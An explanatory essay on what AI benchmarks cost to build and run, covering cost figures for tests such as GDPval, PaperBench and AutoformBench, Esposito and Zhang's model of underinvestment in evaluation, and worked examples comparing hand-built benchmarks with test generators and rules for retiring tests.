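### What it costs to build a test

On an Epoch AI podcast, Tom Adamczewski guessed that OpenAI had probably spent millions of dollars on GDPval. The size of the benchmark makes this plausible. Its 1,320 tasks take professionals about seven hours each, so completing them all once would take about 9,240 hours and cost about $924,000 at $100 an hour. That excludes the cost of writing the tasks, reviewing them and grading the models' work.

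Timing people is expensive too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, used 170 tasks. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours, or about 15 months of full-time work for one person. On the two sets with the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and failed attempts don't count towards a task's average time. Thomas Kwa, a co-author, replied to abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) that good tasks are very expensive to create, so the team had made as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. He said it had already spent over $150,000.

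The evidence that benchmarks are getting more expensive to build is mostly testimony from the people who build them. Adamczewski thinks benchmarks cost more to build as AI becomes able to do more impressive tasks. METR staff who replied to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* also expected long tasks to become much harder to make.

### What it costs to run one

Running costs vary enormously. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on construction finance, estimates that one full run would cost $35 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $57 with Claude Opus 4.8. By contrast, the researchers behind *AutoformBench* (2026), which asks models to translate advanced mathematics into Lean, spent $125,606 on nine models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects figures for many other tests, including the middle four in this table:

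| Test | One run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CFAgentBench | 40 finance tasks, five attempts each | $35 to $57 |
| GAIA | One agent on a set of general assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| HELM (2022) | One language model in 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning contests | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| AutoformBench | One model on 341 tasks | about $14,000 on average |

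*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of about $800 to test one agent on eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars, but a team may need dozens of passes while it builds an agent.

Much of the variation in cost comes from the model and its settings. On a web-browsing test, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) paid about $4,800 to run its general index on Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort and about $1,200 to run it on GPT-5.5 at medium effort. The two models got the same score.

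Repeated runs make results more reliable but cost more. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks, so eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. According to Hugging Face, the leaderboard has paused its testing of new models to work on reliability.

Whether an evaluation gets cheaper to run over time depends on which models people test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, but frontier models became 3 to 18 times as expensive to run each year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. Checking whether a cheap model has reached last year's standard therefore costs less each year, while testing the newest models costs more.

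Redwood Research attributes the rising cost per task to longer tasks, but estimates that models still cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks at their 50% time horizon. At that rate, timing one person on such a task costs as much as about 33 attempts by a model.

### Where evaluators can save money

Evaluators can run ordinary question sets with far less computation. Hugging Face describes research that reduced the computation for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking, and a method that estimates MMLU scores from 100 of its 14,000 questions with an error of about 2%. For agents, the largest reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping only tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time.

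That filter is good for ranking today's agents, but it removes the hardest tasks, which leave room to measure improvement. A builder who uses it should keep those tasks for testing later models.

AutoformBench shows that headroom can be expensive. None of the nine models solved 59 of its tasks, and the attempts on those tasks cost $29,921, or 24% of the total. Those attempts showed that the benchmark was hard but didn't help rank the models. The researchers could have tried the strongest model first and skipped the others wherever it failed, but they would have missed any task that only a weaker model could solve. That risk is real, because another 66 tasks were each solved by exactly one model.

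Automatic grading doesn't always save much. In PaperBench, an attempt at one paper with OpenAI's o1 costs about $400. Grading it costs $66 with a small model as the judge, but about $830 with o1. For $830, an expert paid $100 an hour could spend more than eight hours grading it. Adamczewski points out that human grading used to be far too expensive for benchmarks with a thousand items, but may make sense when a test has only a few outputs, each expensive to produce.

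OpenAI also made a cheaper version of PaperBench that doesn't run the code. It roughly halves the cost of the attempts and cuts grading to $10 per paper, but the score no longer shows whether the agent reproduced the paper's results.

Hugging Face recommends that evaluators share their detailed records so that others don't have to pay for the same runs. It claims that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the methods of shrinking tests combined. Its figures don't support this for agent tests, where using each result twice saves half the cost and the filter saves 50% to 71%. Sharing is more valuable for tests that train a new model on every attempt, because nobody has a general way to shrink those.

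### Esposito and Zhang's model

Esposito and Zhang offer an explanation of why new tests might keep getting more expensive and why too few people pay for them. Each item's power to distinguish the best models, which peaks when its difficulty matches their capability, counts towards a weighted total, B. A model's score is

s = q + ξ + ε / B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is a bias and ε is random error. The variance of a score around the model's true quality is then

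Var(ξ) + σ² / B²

where σ² is the variance of ε. Doubling B cuts the random part to a quarter. Esposito and Zhang call B validity, but in this formula it behaves more like precision, because raising it does nothing to the bias.

In the model, the lowest cost of an item with difficulty θ, C(θ), is assumed to rise faster and faster as θ increases. Informative items must roughly match the capability of the best AI models in difficulty, so every improvement in those models makes replacement items more expensive, and by a growing amount.

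A benchmark's builder invests less than would be best for society, because researchers, customers and regulators use the results without paying. If the benchmark is worth V(B) to society and the builder invests I at a cost of C(I), the best investment for society maximises V(B) − C(I). The builder receives only a fraction α of the value and therefore maximises αV(B) − C(I).

The shortfall can be large. Suppose a benchmark's value grows with the square root of the money spent on it. A builder who receives half the value will then spend only a quarter of the amount that would be best for society, and one who receives a fifth will spend only 4% of that amount.

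In the model, renewal also takes continuing effort. If a benchmark has 500 informative items and 5% of them lose their value each month, the builder needs 25 new informative ones a month to keep the total steady.

### What the model proves

The proofs are short, and some conclusions are close to the assumptions. If an item's information peaks when its difficulty matches the best models, easy items must lose value as models improve. If builders receive less than the full value of their work, they must invest too little under standard assumptions about costs and benefits. Esposito and Zhang assume, without proof, that harder items cost disproportionately more.

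They also assume that an item's difficulty depends on the quality of the expert judgement that goes into it. This rules out a program that makes harder items at little extra cost, so we can't conclude from the model that general methods will fail. If such a program existed and its items were valid, old items would still lose value, but replacing them wouldn't have to become more expensive.

The claim about underinvestment is plausible for public benchmarks but less so for private ones. AI companies benefit directly from knowing whether their own models work, and they can keep their tests to themselves. Esposito and Zhang point out that a company has an incentive to promote benchmarks that favour its models. There may therefore be plenty of money for evaluation overall but too little for independent tests. Nobody has measured α, which Esposito and Zhang list as a question for future research.

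Their evidence that top experts are scarce comes from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation, and covers over 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. They earned an average of 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and the top quarter earned 35% to 50% more. After allowing for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

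micro1 benefits if customers believe that top experts are scarce, so independent data would be more convincing. The figures also show what difficult work pays, not what a difficult benchmark item costs. And the difference isn't huge. For someone whose main job pays $100 an hour, 28 points is $28 an hour, which can't by itself make the cost of items rise steeply.

The cost of each usable question could rise steeply even if hourly pay stays the same, because each one could take more hours to produce. Suppose an expert takes ten hours to write a question, and the builder keeps only those that the best models fail. If models solve half the questions, each usable one takes 20 hours of work. If they solve 90%, it takes 100 hours, and if they solve 95%, it takes 200.

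### The cost of a useful month

An illustrative example shows how building time and lifespan affect the choice between a hand-built benchmark and a generator. All the amounts in it are invented. Suppose a hand-built benchmark costs $1 million and has 14 months of headroom when its builders design it. If they take six months to build it, eight useful months remain. In general,

cost per useful month = building cost / (headroom at design − building time)

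A generator costs $300,000 to develop and $20,000 a month to check, so over two years it costs $780,000.

| Purchase | Total cost | Useful months | Cost per useful month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built benchmark, built in six months | $1,000,000 | 8 | $125,000 |
| Hand-built benchmark, built in three months | $1,000,000 | 11 | about $91,000 |
| Generator | $780,000 | 24 | $32,500 |

Halving the build time to three months lowers the cost of a useful month by 27%. The builders could spend up to $375,000 more to do this without paying more than $125,000 per useful month. Speed matters more when models improve faster. With only nine months of headroom at design, cutting the build from six months to three extends the useful life from three months to six and lowers the cost of each useful month from about $333,000 to about $167,000.

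The generator looks far cheaper, but a month of its results may be worth less. It is the better purchase if a month of its results is worth more than about 26% of a month of results from the slowly built benchmark, or about 36% of a month from the quickly built one. If every test costs another $10,000 a month to run, these thresholds rise to about 31% and 42%.

A longer life for the generator changes little. If it lasted four years instead of two, its monthly cost would fall from $32,500 to $26,250, and it could never fall below the $20,000 spent each month on checking. A short life matters more, because if models mastered the generator's items after six months, each month would cost $70,000 and the thresholds would be 56% and 77%.

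### What a month of results is worth

The comparison therefore depends heavily on validity. One rough way to value a test for ranking models is by how much better it does than guessing, which puts about half of all pairs of models in the right order. If the hand-built benchmark defines the right order, a generated test that gets 63% of pairs right has 26% of the benchmark's value, and one that gets 68% right has 36%.

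The AI-built substitutes that Zhu and colleagues tested got 53% of pairs right on average, which gives them only 6% of the value by this measure. Even a generator that lasted forever would not be worth using at that level, because checking it would take 16% as much effort per month as the slowly built benchmark. Only one of the ten substitutes, which got 69% right, would have passed both thresholds, and nobody could have identified it without the original benchmark's scores.

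A generated test can also match the original scores closely but rank models poorly. Scores on one substitute for SWE-bench Verified differed from the original scores by only 3 percentage points on average, the smallest error of the ten. But the models' original scores were close together, and the substitute ordered only 43% of the pairs of models correctly.

A misleading test can be worse than no test when a developer uses it to decide whether a model is safe. If the test can't bring out a dangerous ability, the developer may drop protections that it would otherwise have kept. The problem would get worse the longer the test kept producing such results.

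When a computer can check the answers, a generated test may be nearly as valid as one written by experts. If so, the generator in the example is clearly the better choice, but someone still has to check whether its test is valid. Covering two years with slowly built benchmarks would take three of them and cost $3 million, while the generator and one such benchmark would together cost $1.78 million. The builders could compare the two rankings for eight months, then decide how far to trust the generator for the remaining time.

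### Small releases and faster building

On the Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham calls an early release of a few hard items a "trial balloon". He adds that developers can give an AI agent one of the intended tasks by hand before building anything, to see how far it gets. Adamczewski likes the idea of continual small releases, as in open-source software, instead of months of private work followed by a polished paper.

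Suppose a trial costs $50,000, takes a month, contributes nothing to the final benchmark, and always reveals whether models can already do the tasks. In the example with the six-month build, the trial would be worth running if the benchmark had more than about an 18% chance of being useless on release. In practice, the builders can usually keep the trial items, so a smaller risk would justify the trial. The risk is real, since models could already do many of MirrorCode's early tasks before its release.

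More staff can shorten some parts of the work. Adamczewski thinks three engineers would have made MirrorCode much faster to build, though he is less sure that a team of 20 would gain as much by growing to 50 or 100. Many mathematicians can write problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems at the same time, but Burnham reviews every problem himself, so his time limits the pace.

AI can also shorten the build. When pressed for a number, Adamczewski guessed that it made his benchmark work twice as fast, but he was very uncertain and noted that people are bad at estimating this. A twofold speed-up across the whole process would turn the six-month build into the three-month one. If it applied to only half of the work, the build would take four and a half months and each useful month would cost about $105,000.

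The smaller gain is more likely for benchmarks that depend on unusual ideas. Adamczewski shares Burnham's doubts about how well AI chooses tasks, although he noticed that newer models made better suggestions. Burnham guessed that AI would be able to build a whole benchmark on request in six months to three years, and thought the later end more likely.

### Do rising stakes justify rising costs?

Adamczewski argues that benchmarks are becoming more valuable as well as more expensive, because knowing what AI can do matters more as it becomes more powerful. If every other benchmark were saturated, the one that wasn't would be extremely valuable. Burnham suggests measuring spending on benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue, and says that some of these companies have annual budgets in the tens of billions of dollars. A $1 million benchmark is 0.01% of a $10 billion budget.

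This is a good argument that society can afford better tests, but it doesn't show that anyone will pay for them. In Esposito and Zhang's model, higher stakes make a benchmark more valuable to everyone, but its builder still receives only part of that value. They recommend public funding for evaluation institutes that are independent of the companies they test. More money also can't make up for all of the lost time, because experts need years of training and some steps have to happen in order.

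Independent institutes would do the most good by focusing on work that companies have the least reason to invest in, such as expert tests of specific dangers and checks on whether generated tests are valid. Companies already have good reasons to pay for tests that help them improve their products.

Esposito and Zhang also recommend keeping current items secret while publishing how the builders choose experts, check for leaks and retire old items. This would help outsiders judge a test without seeing the answers, although secrecy can't stop models from improving.

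### When to revise or retire a test

Akhtar and colleagues advise builders to decide at the design stage when they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark. This makes it harder to keep or drop a test based on whether its results are flattering. They also recommend publishing the uncertainty and the spread among the top models along with the best score, so that readers can see when a test is losing its ability to distinguish those models.

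If the top models' scores are too close to separate, the benchmark's builders should first find out why. If the models have mastered a valid test, its result still stands and the builders can move on to harder tasks. If the test is too small or has too many faulty items, they may be able to repair it.

A test can also stop being useful for one purpose while remaining useful for another, so each purpose needs its own mix of methods and its own rule for when to stop using a test. The percentages in this table are rules of thumb.

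| Use | Mix of methods | Revise the test when | Retire it from this use when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the best models | Mostly fresh items that a computer can score, plus a small expert-written test to check the order at the top | The leaders' scores are too close to separate but still well below the ceiling | Harder items no longer separate the leaders, or most remaining failures come from faulty items |
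| Tracking progress over years | Tests with adjustable difficulty, linked on a combined scale by models that took both old and new tests | The best score passes about 80%, while there is still time to overlap with a successor | All the models of interest score above 90%; keep the old results as a link |
| Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold | Mostly tests that specialists build for that danger, plus expert testing; fresh items where success is easy to check | A model comes close to the pass mark, or items leak | A model reaches the pass mark, because the test can no longer rule out the danger |
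| Predicting usefulness in practice | Mostly real work that people grade, plus generated tasks for breadth and a model judge that people check regularly | Tasks go out of date, or the judge and the human graders start to disagree | Scores keep rising but clients or employers don't accept more of the work |
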